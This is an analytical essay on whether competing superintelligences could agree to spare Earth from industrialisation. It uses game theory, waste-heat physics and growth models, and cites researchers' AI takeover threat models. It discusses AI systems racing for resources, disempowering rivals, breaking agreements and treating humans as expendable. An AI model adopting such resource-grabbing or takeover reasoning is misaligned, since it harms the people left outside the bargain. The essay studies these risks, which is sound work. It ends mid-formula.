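# Whether Competing Superintelligences Could Agree to Leave Earth as a Protected Commons

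## What it would mean to leave Earth as a protected commons

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including strategy and engineering. Suppose two of them exist, they want different things, and neither can subdue the other. Each controls factories, power stations and rockets. Either could build its next factory more quickly on Earth than on the Moon or among the asteroids, because Earth already has the ore, water and power grid. But heavy industry on the scale these systems could reach would make Earth uninhabitable for the eight billion people who live there. If the two agreed not to build on Earth, and kept to the agreement, Earth would be a protected commons, meaning a planet that no competitor may use for industry, under rules that all of them accept.

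An agreement to leave Earth as a protected commons assumes that power stays divided among several superintelligences, and it may not. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein distinguish a unipolar outcome, in which one superintelligence shapes the future, from a multipolar one, in which several do. In their model, the outcome depends on three lengths of time: how long the first powerful AI needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower the others, how long the second needs to prepare a defense, and how far the second lags behind the first. The first AI ends up alone whenever its attack time is shorter than the lag and the defense time combined. With an average attack time of 30 units, a defense time of 3 and a lag of 15, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 percent. With an attack time of 6 and a lag of 60, it is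 close to certain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect fast attacks, which in their model makes a multipolar outcome less likely than a unipolar one. They would still prefer a multipolar outcome, because a few superintelligences out of many might side with humanity, but they worry that it could bring a long, indecisive war with humanity as a "civilian casualty."

### Races, commons and games

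In a resource race, each party expands as fast as it can because the faster one ends up with a larger share. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an industrial explosion that opens up new resources could reward whoever is most willing to grab them first. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Damon Binder, the research organization Forethought gives roughly one doubling a year as the headline estimate for a self-replicating economy with free labor. At that rate, if two economies start out equal and one pauses for a year, the other is twice its size from then on.

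In economics, a commons is a resource that many can draw on and from which nobody can easily exclude others, such as a fishery on the high seas. Users who each take what suits them can ruin it for all. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three competing AI reservation systems in San Francisco that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Each system does its job flawlessly, but restaurants overbook in response, prices surge, and hundreds of people cannot dine while tables stand empty.

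If two superintelligences industrialized Earth, they would create an externality, which is harm that one party's actions impose on others without compensation. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the example of pollution from an AI that makes paperclips. Some of the damage from each AI would fall on its rival, which could complain, pay the other to stop, or retaliate. Most would fall on people, who may be unable to do any of those things. Neither AI would take people's losses into account unless it cared about them or someone gave it a reason to.

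An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior in which no party can do better by changing only its own behavior. Everyone driving on the right is one, and so is everyone driving on the left. As Trivedi and colleagues point out, most coordination problems have several equilibria, some much better than others, and the danger is settling into a bad one.

Two simple games show why it matters how the AIs rank the outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each AI does better by building on Earth whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to build, even though both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each AI prefers to stay off Earth as long as it expects the other to stay off, perhaps because it values a living planet for research more than a head start. Mutual restraint and mutual exploitation are then both equilibria, and fear alone can move the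 AIs from restraint to exploitation. Credible reassurance could be enough to save Earth in an assurance game, but it would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because an AI that felt sure of its rival's restraint would still gain by building.

Any negotiation also depends on what happens if talks fail, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. No party will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than that outcome. An AI that expects to win most of Earth in unrestricted competition will want something in return for staying away, while one that expects a ruinous war will accept nearly anything.

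### What a deal could forbid

"Sparing Earth" can mean very different things, so the parties to a deal would have to choose one meaning. The prohibitions below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and each row includes all those above it.

| The deal forbids | What a competitor may still do |
|---|---|
| Killing people | Use the whole planet, as long as people survive somewhere |
| Destroying the biosphere for fuel, material or room | Build on barren ground and let the waste heat go where it will |
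| Heating the atmosphere or oceans | Surround the Sun with collectors and leave Earth dark |
| Blocking sunlight | Dig up the crust and ship it away |
| Mining or dismantling the planet | Expand everywhere except Earth |

The prohibitions have to accumulate, because each one alone leaves open some way of losing what it tries to save.

A ban on killing people would not protect the rest of Earth. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt describes an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere while keeping humans alive in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which is called uploading. Greenblatt ranks uploads as needing the fewest resources, living bodies as needing more, and an intact Earth as needing the most, though probably still under a billionth of what AIs could eventually reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who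 has warned of extinction from AI for two decades, notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain all of humanity. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted only to keep people alive, or had promised only that, would have very little reason to preserve the forests.

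The biosphere could be burned as fuel. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has guessed, quoting the figure from memory, that burning a square meter of it would yield about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same spot. That gain would come only once, so a ban on burning the biosphere would probably be among the easier clauses to agree on.

Heat is harder, because every factory produces it. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out how far waste heat alone, with no greenhouse gases involved, warms a planet like Earth. Their formula is

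ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

where T₀ is the surface temperature without waste heat (about 288 kelvin), ΔT the warming, Q the waste heat per square meter, S the incoming sunlight at the top of the atmosphere (about 1,361 watts per square meter) and A the share that the planet reflects (about 0.3). Human industry now gives off some 0.04 watts per square meter, which is negligible. Ten doublings would bring that to 41 watts, and the formula then gives a warming of nearly 12 degrees Celsius. At one percent growth a year, ten doublings take seven centuries. At one doubling a year they take ten years, though the oceans would need longer to catch up. Solar power on the ground softens the problem without removing it, since panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. So an AI that set out to cover the surface with data centers, an example that *The three main doctrines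 on the future of AI* (2025) uses, would end Earth's habitability without any intention of doing so. A clause against heating would need a number in it, a ceiling on total waste heat, and presumably some rule about who may use how much of it.

A competitor could also take Earth's sunlight without touching the planet. A Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun, would leave Earth to freeze. An agreement that banned only building on Earth would permit this. The rules therefore have to extend well beyond Earth, at least far enough to require a gap in the collectors that lets sunlight reach it.

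The strongest prohibition covers mining and dismantling Earth. Human history shows that the planet can stay habitable with some mining, so a deal could allow a little of it. However, it is easier to tell whether a rival has any mine at all than whether its mine is too large, which is a practical reason for a complete ban.

### Closed to all, owned by one, or spared out of care

A protected commons is off limits to everyone, at least for industry, unlike an ordinary commons, which anyone can use and which is ruined as a result. Antarctica is probably the closest existing example. Seven states claim parts of it, most others recognize none of the claims, and the treaty parties have banned mining there.

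Unlike a commons, a reserve has an owner. One superintelligence could hold Earth as its territory, keep the others out and choose to preserve it. This might look exactly like a commons to people living there, but Earth's protection would depend on the owner's ability to defend the border and on its preferences, and the owner could change its mind without breaking any promise.

Thompson offers a selfish reason for an owner to hold back. An AI with no rivals nearby can take everything people produce, or it can tax them and leave enough that they keep producing. It taxes if

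δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is the payoff from taking everything now, s the smaller payoff in each later period from a ruined population, T the steady payoff from taxation, and δ, between 0 and 1, the weight that the AI gives to the next period relative to this one. With S at 10, T at 5 and s at 1, any δ above about 0.56 will do, and Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be far more patient than that. In a variant with several equally strong AIs, each can plunder only its own area, and people can flee to a milder one. That is an Earth with several owners and no commons.

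In both versions, however, the AI is preserving human output and has no interest in the planet itself. Thompson argues that this output is valuable because of comparative advantage, since even an AI that is better at everything gains by leaving people the tasks that would waste its own time. Yudkowsky objects that comparative advantage assumes both traders continue to exist, and that it is not always profitable to give horses enough hay to live on. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger here, because the AI in Thompson's model can trade, tax or steal, but it cannot remove the people and put machines on the same land, as a superintelligence could.

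An AI that cares slightly about people may hold back without being asked if it gives up little by doing so, whereas a party to an agreement holds back because its rivals do. Greenblatt thinks that a very small motive to keep humans alive would usually be enough to keep industrial expansion from killing them, but lists as one exception a massive industrial race among AIs that fail to coordinate. In such a race, an AI might care about people and build over them anyway, because abstaining alone would mean giving up a substantial part of its resources. An agreement would solve this problem by having its rivals abstain too. If all the AIs were wholly indifferent to people, however, it is unclear which of them would propose sparing Earth.

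### Soares and Christiano

Much of the argument about whether AIs would spare Earth goes back to an exchange in 2023. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argued that an AI truly indifferent to people could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, and would take anything that yields more resources than collecting it uses. He was answering the claim, often made, that such an AI would leave Earth alone because space holds so much more. He added that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which gives the first a reason to get rid of them early.

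Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should quantify his argument. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by something like a month and reduce its final resources so little that even a faint preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh the loss. He also thought the side effects of rapid industry were a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. He still put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions closer to 50 percent than 99, and thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AIs. An AI fighting a peer can gain a great deal by expanding a few days faster, even though the extra speed adds almost nothing to what AI society as a whole ends up with.

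Soares answered that he does not "particularly expect drawn-out resource fights," and traced the disagreement to how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. He granted that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something like humans, but did not count it as survival if the AI built an optimized facsimile of them. The first answer matters most for a bargain, because an AI that wins quickly has nobody to bargain with, and only its own preferences can save Earth. If Christiano is right, people die because rivals that could all have spared them at trivial loss to themselves did not trust one another to do it, and a working agreement would remove what he takes to be the main cause. Soares's view has changed little since. In the online resources to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, he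 and Yudkowsky still say the most likely outcome is that AI consumes Earth for its resources.

Nobody can settle this by observation, because machine superintelligence "doesn't exist yet," as Yudkowsky and Soares write in a book passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas program. The evidence consists of theory, analogies with human treaties and markets, and results from far weaker systems. Trivedi and colleagues argue that greater capability may make shared problems worse, since a better exploiter upsets existing arrangements faster, but they have not measured this in anything like a superintelligence. They also cite pricing algorithms that learned to hold prices above the competitive level without any explicit communication, so the rivals showed restraint toward each other while customers paid more.

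## What sparing Earth costs all competitors together, and what it costs one

Christiano asked Soares for numbers, and the easiest one to work out is how much sunlight Earth takes up. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius R of 6,370 kilometers at a distance d of 150 million kilometers. Sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4πd² and the disc covers πR² of it, so Earth's share is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

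or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. If several superintelligences surrounded the Sun with collectors and left a gap for Earth, they would lose this much of their income between them. It is the first item in the collective cost, meaning what all competitors together lose if every one of them spares Earth.

Yudkowsky starts from the same figure but doesn't find it reassuring. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he compares it to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault would never miss the money, but that doesn't lead him to send it to a stranger. He might spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wealth would explain almost nothing about why he bought it. Readers objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, that billions of people could ask him for $77 while there is only one Earth,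 and that humanity is asking to keep something it already has. These objections concern what might motivate Arnault, so they don't refute Yudkowsky's point that a low price is no reason to buy, though a low price does mean that a weak reason could be enough. Another reader pointed out, however, that keeping people alive becomes more expensive once machines have started to take the planet apart. Air and food are free today, but people would then need a sealed habitat, and an AI that valued a person's life at one dollar might not pay for one.

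A competitor that plans to expand beyond the Solar System would lose far less by giving up the sunlight that reaches Earth than by delaying its expansion. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that all the stars we could ever reach emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Earth intercepts 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is 5 parts in 10³⁰ of that total. Delay matters more because the expansion of space keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. The affectable universe, Ord's term for the region that a signal sent today could still reach, has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year a year. Since volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the region loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or one part in 5 billion. That is roughly three of its 20 billion galaxies. At this rate, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion, and a million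 years' delay loses about 0.02 percent.

Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between one part in a billion and one in a trillion of its resources by killing people. Ord's figure for a one-month delay falls well within that range, as does the figure for a year. Christiano thinks people who expect a very abrupt takeoff, as Soares does, should put the delay at hours or days instead of a month. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year, and he treats this slowdown as the main loss.

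The slowdown also explains why preserving Earth intact means giving up more resources than just keeping people alive. People in shelters need some power and material, but industry outside the shelters could produce as much heat and pollution as its owners liked. Preserving Earth means restricting industry there while little exists anywhere else. Greenblatt's ceiling of a billionth of resources already allows for this. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth.

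A short delay may not set the competitors back if they use the time to improve their spacecraft, because the journeys would take billions of years. Ord notes that a one-year wait would lose no time overall if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate in *Eternity in six hours* that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy.

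These figures assume a patient AI. Greenblatt lists impatience among the cases in which a faint wish to keep people alive would not save them. An AI that discounted the future at 5 percent a year, as a human investor might, would count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.4 percent, some 250 million times the loss in galaxies from the same delay. Even a discount rate of around a thousandth of a percent a year would make the loss one part in a million. The figures also depend on where the AI wants its resources. Earth makes up about half the rock in the four inner planets, and the whole asteroid belt has only about 3 percent of the Moon's mass. The much larger resources elsewhere in space therefore matter less to an AI that wants a great deal of rock close to the Sun soon.

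### Why industry would start on Earth

Sparing Earth would require no restraint if the competitors preferred to build elsewhere. The usual claim is that they would prefer Earth, because its resources are the easiest to obtain early on.

The strongest reason to use Earth is its existing industry. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how today's economy could turn itself into one that builds mostly machines, and finds that installed capacity limits early growth. Each industry can grow only as fast as its present equipment allows, while other growing industries compete for its output. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again, even with heavy investment. The machine tools, power stations and ports that would support this early growth are all on Earth.

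A competitor that started on the Moon would have to bring a seed factory and grow it. If the seed ran on one megawatt, the lunar economy's power supply would have to double 24 times to match what its rival on Earth had on the first day, since humanity uses about 18 terawatts.

Earth's ores are another advantage. Water and volcanic activity have concentrated metals in its crust over billions of years, and even so, miners process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. The Moon has had almost no liquid water to concentrate its metals. *Tech I'm skeptical of and why* quotes the engineer Casey Handmer's view that space contains no known commodity that anyone could sell on Earth. That is a good argument against asteroid mining as a business for people, but a much weaker one against mining by an AI that would use the metal where it found it.

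Factories on Earth can also dump their heat into rivers, seas and air, while factories in space can only radiate it. A plant in space that gave off one gigawatt of heat at room temperature would need about a square kilometer of radiator, emitting from both sides.

Moving material off Earth also takes energy. Each kilogram needs half the square of the escape velocity, which is about 63 megajoules from Earth and 3 from the Moon. Sixty-three megajoules is about 17 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a dollar at five cents per kilowatt-hour. *Tech I'm skeptical of and why* gives around $2,000 per kilogram for a launch on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and $100 as probably the lowest price anyone can hope for. Nearly all of that pays for machinery, labor and rockets that lift mostly their own fuel, and a superintelligence might find ways to cut all of these costs. The energy matters more once industry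 becomes very efficient. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the laws of thermodynamics require somewhere between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules to make a kilogram of most materials. Lifting a kilogram off Earth could therefore take more energy than making it, which makes Earth a poor place to build things for use in space, though still a good one for things that stay there.

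A competitor that spares Earth may lose little, because the seed for an industry in space need not be large. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit is a 500-ton self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, and they think 30 grams might be enough. Escaping Earth's gravity takes 63 megajoules per kilogram, so a one-gigawatt power station could supply the energy for 500 tons in about nine hours. In open space, a solar panel collects perhaps five to seven times its average on the ground, and it doesn't need to store power for the night or withstand rain and wind. However, Freitas's probe needed 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel so slowly. His assumptions were very cautious, and a superintelligence would surely do better, but nobody has shown that a factory on the Moon could copy itself as fast as one in an industrial region on Earth.

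I'd expect

A defender of going to space first might answer that Earth's lead would be brief, and the figures support this. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that solar panels covering all of Earth's land would yield about 6,000 terawatts, between eight and nine doublings of present human power use. Cesium and iodine reserves would run short at around 100 terawatts, and tin near 1,000. So Earth is probably the easiest resource to use for the first several doublings but would constrain growth afterwards. In a race, though, those early doublings may matter most.

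Living matter would add little. The biosphere holds about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly 80 percent of it in plants, and burning it all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. Earth intercepts 1.5 × 10²² joules of sunlight a day at the top of the atmosphere, so the biosphere is worth about a day and a third of sunlight. Soares's guess of ten days' worth per square meter is close to this if applied to land, since land covers under a third of the planet and only about half the sunlight reaches the ground. The temptation to burn the forests is strongest at the very beginning, because the biosphere could power an industry running on humanity's present power supply for 35 years, but would last less than two weeks after ten doublings.

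### How fast a robot economy could double

What a month is worth to a competitor depends on its doubling time, the time its economy takes to double its productive capacity. Binder estimates this from government tables that record what each of about 400 American industries buys from all the others. As *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains, the calculation adds how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, and then finds the fastest rate at which the whole economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. For an economy with a single industry, the answer fits on one line:

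g = (1 − a) / k − w

Here g is the yearly growth rate, a the share of output that the industry uses up as materials, k the equipment it needs per unit of yearly output, and w the share of equipment that wears out each year. With invented values of a = 0.5, k = 0.67 and w = 0.06, g is about 0.69, and the economy doubles in a year.

Binder's estimates for the real economy, with robots in place of workers, depend on how much he lets production methods change:

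| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Current methods, no fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |
| Current methods, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Current methods, all output reinvested | About a year |
| Faster methods, including the best from past decades | Four to eight months |
| Advanced solar power, counting the energy system alone | Ten days to a month |

The estimate of four to eight months assumes cheaper, short-lived equipment and more use of labor, which robots would make plentiful. The estimate for solar power is based on energy payback time. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce enough energy to make another, which limits how fast an economy running on such panels can grow. Present solar installations need about a year, largely because their makers build them to last for decades. In *The AI Industrial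 Explosion*, Binder designs a system to last only one year and cuts the payback time to about ten days, including storage and a thousand kilometers of transmission lines. With factories and construction delays included, the doubling time is 16 days. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than panels and could well make the rest of the economy grow more slowly.

Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week, and the limits natural resources might set, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*. One reader, reposting Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show explosive growth is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, since the tables show what machines could do if their owners put everything into growth. Rivals in a resource race are the owners most likely to do so.

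### Heat comes before dismantling

If machines took Earth apart, the waste heat would kill people long before the work was done. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes more than 2 × 10³² joules, about a week of the Sun's entire output. If the work released waste heat at 41 watts per square meter, it would take over 300 million years. Even that rate would warm the surface by nearly 12 degrees Celsius, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula. Doing it much faster would heat the surface far beyond what people can survive.

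The ten doublings that bring waste heat to 41 watts per square meter would take ten years if industry doubled every year, five years if it doubled every six months, and ten months if it doubled every 30 days. After six doublings, waste heat would be about as large as the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added so far. The oceans would slow the warming, but 41 watts per square meter is enough to warm the top hundred meters of the sea by a degree roughly every 80 days. Balbi and Lingam's formula also leaves out the extra water vapor that warmer air holds, which would trap more heat and probably increase the final warming.

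*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that computing produces waste heat in strict proportion to its scale and speed, and that Earth's thermal balance leaves little room for more heat. This proportion holds only if efficiency stays fixed. Better chips do more computation per joule, but a competitor in a race would probably use the saved energy to run more chips.

If the power came from sunlight on the ground, land might run out before the heat became unbearable. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a future in which solar panels and machine infrastructure become more profitable than farms. Food supplies dwindle, pollution harmless to machines builds up, and most of the remaining people starve, although nobody set out to kill them. The scenario is a story without probabilities, but it fits Binder's arithmetic,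 since an economy that doubled every month could cover all the land in under nine months.

### The private cost

The private cost is what one competitor loses if it spares Earth and its rivals do not. Suppose two rivals start out equal and both double every D days. One stops growing for t days to spare Earth, and the other carries on. During that time the second rival grows by a factor of 2^(t/D), and if both then grow at the same rate, it stays ahead by that factor for good. The share of the one that paused is

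1 / (1 + 2^(t/D))

A 30-day pause cuts its share from 50 percent to 33.3 percent if the doubling time is 30 days, and to 48.6 percent if the doubling time is 365 days. The table gives the share for other values, and its last row gives the collective loss, by Ord's figures, if everyone pauses.

| Doubling time | 7-day pause | 30-day pause | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 33% | 5% | Practically nothing |
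| 30 days | 46% | 33% | 0.02% |
| 180 days | 49.3% | 47% | 20% |
| 365 days | 49.7% | 48.6% | 33% |
| Lost if all pause | 4 parts in a trillion | 16 parts in a trillion | 200 parts in a trillion |

If two equal competitors have a doubling time of 30 days and only one pauses for a month, it loses a third of what it would have had. If both pause, each loses about one part in 60 billion. A competitor therefore loses some 20 billion times as much by pausing alone as by pausing together with its rival. The fraction lost by pausing alone grows with the number of rivals. Among ten equal competitors, one that pauses alone falls from a 10 percent share to about 5 percent, losing nearly half its share.

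How much competitors lose by sparing Earth depends on what sparing it requires. Christiano's figure of one month is for keeping Earth livable, which would hurt a competitor that did it alone but leave it free to use much of the industry already there. A competitor that alone gave up Earth from the first day would lose almost everything. The lunar competitor, with its one-megawatt seed, starts 24 doublings behind, and against a rival that had all of Earth's industry and grew just as fast, it would end up with a share of about 6 parts in 100 million. If every competitor started over this way and doubled once a year, together they would lose 24 years, or about 5 parts in a billion of what they could reach.

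A competitor that spares Earth might also keep growing, only more slowly. If its doubling time is D′ where its rival's is D, then after T days it is as far behind as if it had stood still for

t = T(1 − D/D′)

days. Ninety days at a doubling time of 45 days, against a rival's 30, cost as much as a 30-day standstill. Giving up fossil fuels would be a handicap of this kind. With current technology, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year for today's energy mix and 0.48 for an economy that runs on solar power. A competitor that went without coal and gas while its rival burned them would hold 34 percent after one year and 12 percent after three. Better solar technology would remove most of this handicap, so the pressure to burn fossil fuels would be greatest early on.

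If space offers faster growth than Earth, D′ is smaller than D, t becomes negative, and sparing Earth is an advantage. This will probably happen eventually, since land, scarce elements and heat all limit growth on Earth. A competitor would then leave without any agreement. But by then it might have wrecked the climate, because Earth would become unlivable for people well before it became unattractive to machines.

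The formula also assumes that growth continues and that an early lead determines the final shares, but neither is certain. The leader may run out of cesium and tin first and have to wait while the other catches up. If the rivals had already divided the Solar System by a rule that ignored who had more factories, a pause would only delay each in filling its own part, and the private cost would shrink to about the size of the collective cost.

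Distant galaxies might not go to the early leader either. If each galaxy belongs to whoever arrives first, a month's lead could win nearly all of them, because the follower's probes would reach every galaxy a month late. But if the follower's probes are faster by one part in a billion, they make up the month after about 80 million years of flight, and almost all reachable galaxies are farther away than that. However, a rival with twice the industry would probably also have the better probes.

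A lead could also be worth more than the formula implies. Binder points out that military power rests on industrial capacity, and a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world and gain a decisive advantage. A competitor that had fallen to a third of the total might not be able to defend that share.

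## Why a competitor might break the deal at once

Suppose two equal rivals with a doubling time of 30 days have agreed to stay off Earth, and either could gain a 30-day head start by breaking the agreement alone. By the share formula above, the one that broke it would end up with two thirds of everything and the other with one third. If both stay off Earth, or both use it, each ends up with half.

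Each AI may also value a living Earth by some amount e, measured in the same units. If e = 0.1, the AI values a living Earth as much as a tenth of all the resources the two are competing for. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B spares Earth | B uses Earth |
|---|---|---|
| A spares Earth | 1/2 + e, 1/2 + e | 1/3, 2/3 |
| A uses Earth | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

If only one AI spares Earth, it gets no e, because its rival ruins the planet anyway. The table omits the AIs' combined loss from a month's restraint, which is only about one part in 60 billion.

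If e is zero, each AI does better by using Earth whatever the other does. It gets 2/3 instead of 1/2 if the other spares Earth, and 1/2 instead of 1/3 if the other uses it. Both therefore use Earth and get 1/2 each, the same as if both had spared it. The AIs face no dilemma, because neither would gain from mutual restraint. The whole loss falls on people, who aren't players in this game.

If e is between 0 and 1/6, the AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. With e = 0.1, each gets 0.6 if both keep the deal, but either can get 0.67 by breaking it alone. Both therefore break it, and each gets 0.5.

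When e is above 1/6, the game becomes an assurance game. With e = 0.25, mutual restraint gives each AI 0.75, so neither wants to break a deal that the other is keeping. But an AI that expects its rival to break the deal does better by breaking it too, getting 1/2 instead of 1/3, so mutual use remains an equilibrium. An AI will hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 1/(6e), which is two in three when e = 0.25 and one in three when e = 0.5.

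In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) calls it farfetched that two states would miss the better outcome if coordination were really their only problem, because they could simply talk. He would expect the assurance game to end well for the same reason. But an AI with an e of 0.1 would also claim an e of 0.25 if that kept its rival off Earth for another month.

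An e of 1/6 is also high, since it means valuing a living Earth at a third of everything the AI would otherwise own. The very faint preference that Christiano had in mind might be enough for an AI without rivals, but two AIs that each valued Earth at a billionth of all resources would fall far below the threshold and face a prisoner's dilemma. Slower growth would lower this threshold. If the economy doubled once a year, a 30-day head start would win only 51.4 percent of the resources, and any e above 0.014 would make the situation an assurance game. If it doubled every week, e would have to exceed 0.45.

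### Why repeated play may not help

The usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma is to play it many times, so that each side can punish the other for cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models treaty enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The standard view is that cooperation gets easier as the players give more weight to later rounds, which is called lengthening the "shadow of the future".

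Suppose the payoffs in the table arrive every year, and each AI follows a simple rule: stay off Earth until the other breaks the deal, then use Earth forever. As in Thompson's model, δ is the weight that an AI gives to the next period, here a year, relative to this one. Keeping the deal yields 1/2 + e every year. Breaking it yields 2/3 once and 1/2 in every year after that. The AI keeps the deal if

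(1/2 + e) / (1 − δ) ≥ 2/3 + (δ/2) / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 6e

The AI will keep the deal if δ is at least 0.4 when e = 0.1, or at least 0.94 when e = 0.01. An AI that discounts the future at 5 percent a year would need an e of about 0.008. If its only reason to hurry were that distant galaxies are moving out of reach, at Ord's rate of one part in 5 billion a year, it would need an e of only about 3 parts in 100 billion. If the resource race worked like this, Christiano's faint preference would be enough to save Earth.

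However, the calculation assumes that the two AIs are equals again in the year after the breach. In a resource race, the AI that broke the deal keeps its two-thirds share, so breaking the deal yields 2/3 every year. The condition for keeping the deal then becomes e ≥ 1/6, as in the game played once. Patience no longer matters, because retaliation doesn't reduce that share. More generally, if the AI that breaks the deal ends up with a long-run share s after the retaliation, a very patient AI will keep the deal only if e is at least s − 1/2. If breaking the deal lets it eliminate its rival, s is close to 1, so it will keep the deal only if it values Earth at about half of everything.

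Fearon describes the same problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, repeated encounters can't make peace safe, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate later.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a longer future can even make conflict more likely. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, had 72 students play in pairs for 100 points a round. Each player paid 30 points a round to represent the cost of arming. If both chose to split the points, each kept 20 a round. Either could instead force a coin flip, which destroyed 30 points but gave the winner all 100 points in every later round, with no more fees, and the loser nothing. Students chose the flip 27 percent of the time when the game was certain to end after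 one round, 63 percent when it had a 50 percent chance of continuing after each round, and 66 percent when that chance was 75 percent. Both players chose to split in about half of the one-round games, but in only 8 percent of the games with a 75 percent chance of continuing.

The students were responding sensibly to the payoffs, since the flip earned more on average whenever the chance of another round was above one in three. McBride and Skaperdas also note that the opposite happens in experiments on ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where players cooperate more as further rounds become more likely. Their experiment differed because the loser could never hit back, and peace required both players to keep spending on arms. Without that spending, settling would always have been better in their model. So the result applies to superintelligences only if guarding against a rival takes a lot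 of their resources.

Tingley, a political scientist, also finds that when one side's bargaining strength is about to fall, war becomes more likely the more the future counts. In the model in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996), conflict wastes more when resources can grow faster. An economy that doubles every month is close to the worst case of this that anyone has proposed.

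### A deal that both prefer to war

In the argument so far, the worst that one AI can do to the other is outgrow it. But they could also fight, and Fearon's model of war explains why two parties that would both lose by fighting might fight anyway.

Two states want to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or go to war at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning it all. War is then worth $30 to each of them, so both would prefer any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. In general, if A wins a war with probability p, and war costs A and B the shares c₁ and c₂ of what they are fighting over, both prefer any peaceful division that gives A between

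p − c₁ and p + c₂

If war causes losses, some deals are always better for both sides than fighting, provided that the sides can divide the stakes and don't enjoy gambling. Fearon gives two reasons they might still fail to agree. Each side may have private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misstate it, or one side may stand to gain later by breaking the deal.

A competitor might break the deal at once if striking first gave it an advantage. If a surprise attack raised either side's chance of winning the $100 from 50 to 75 percent, attacking would be worth $55 after the $20 cost of fighting, and no split of $100 gives both sides $55. Both would still prefer an even split to war, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first,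 yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems more likely to prevent one.

Fearon considers shifts in power more important. A state that expects to weaken may attack now, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it later, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The rival might sincerely want to promise moderation, but would have no reason to keep the promise after it had grown. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that this covers several causes of war that Fearon had treated separately, including the advantage of striking first. Fighting breaks out when power shifts by more, in a single step, than peace saves. If war would destroy a fraction d of the stakes, and one side's chance of winning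 is about to rise by Δ, a patient rival attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

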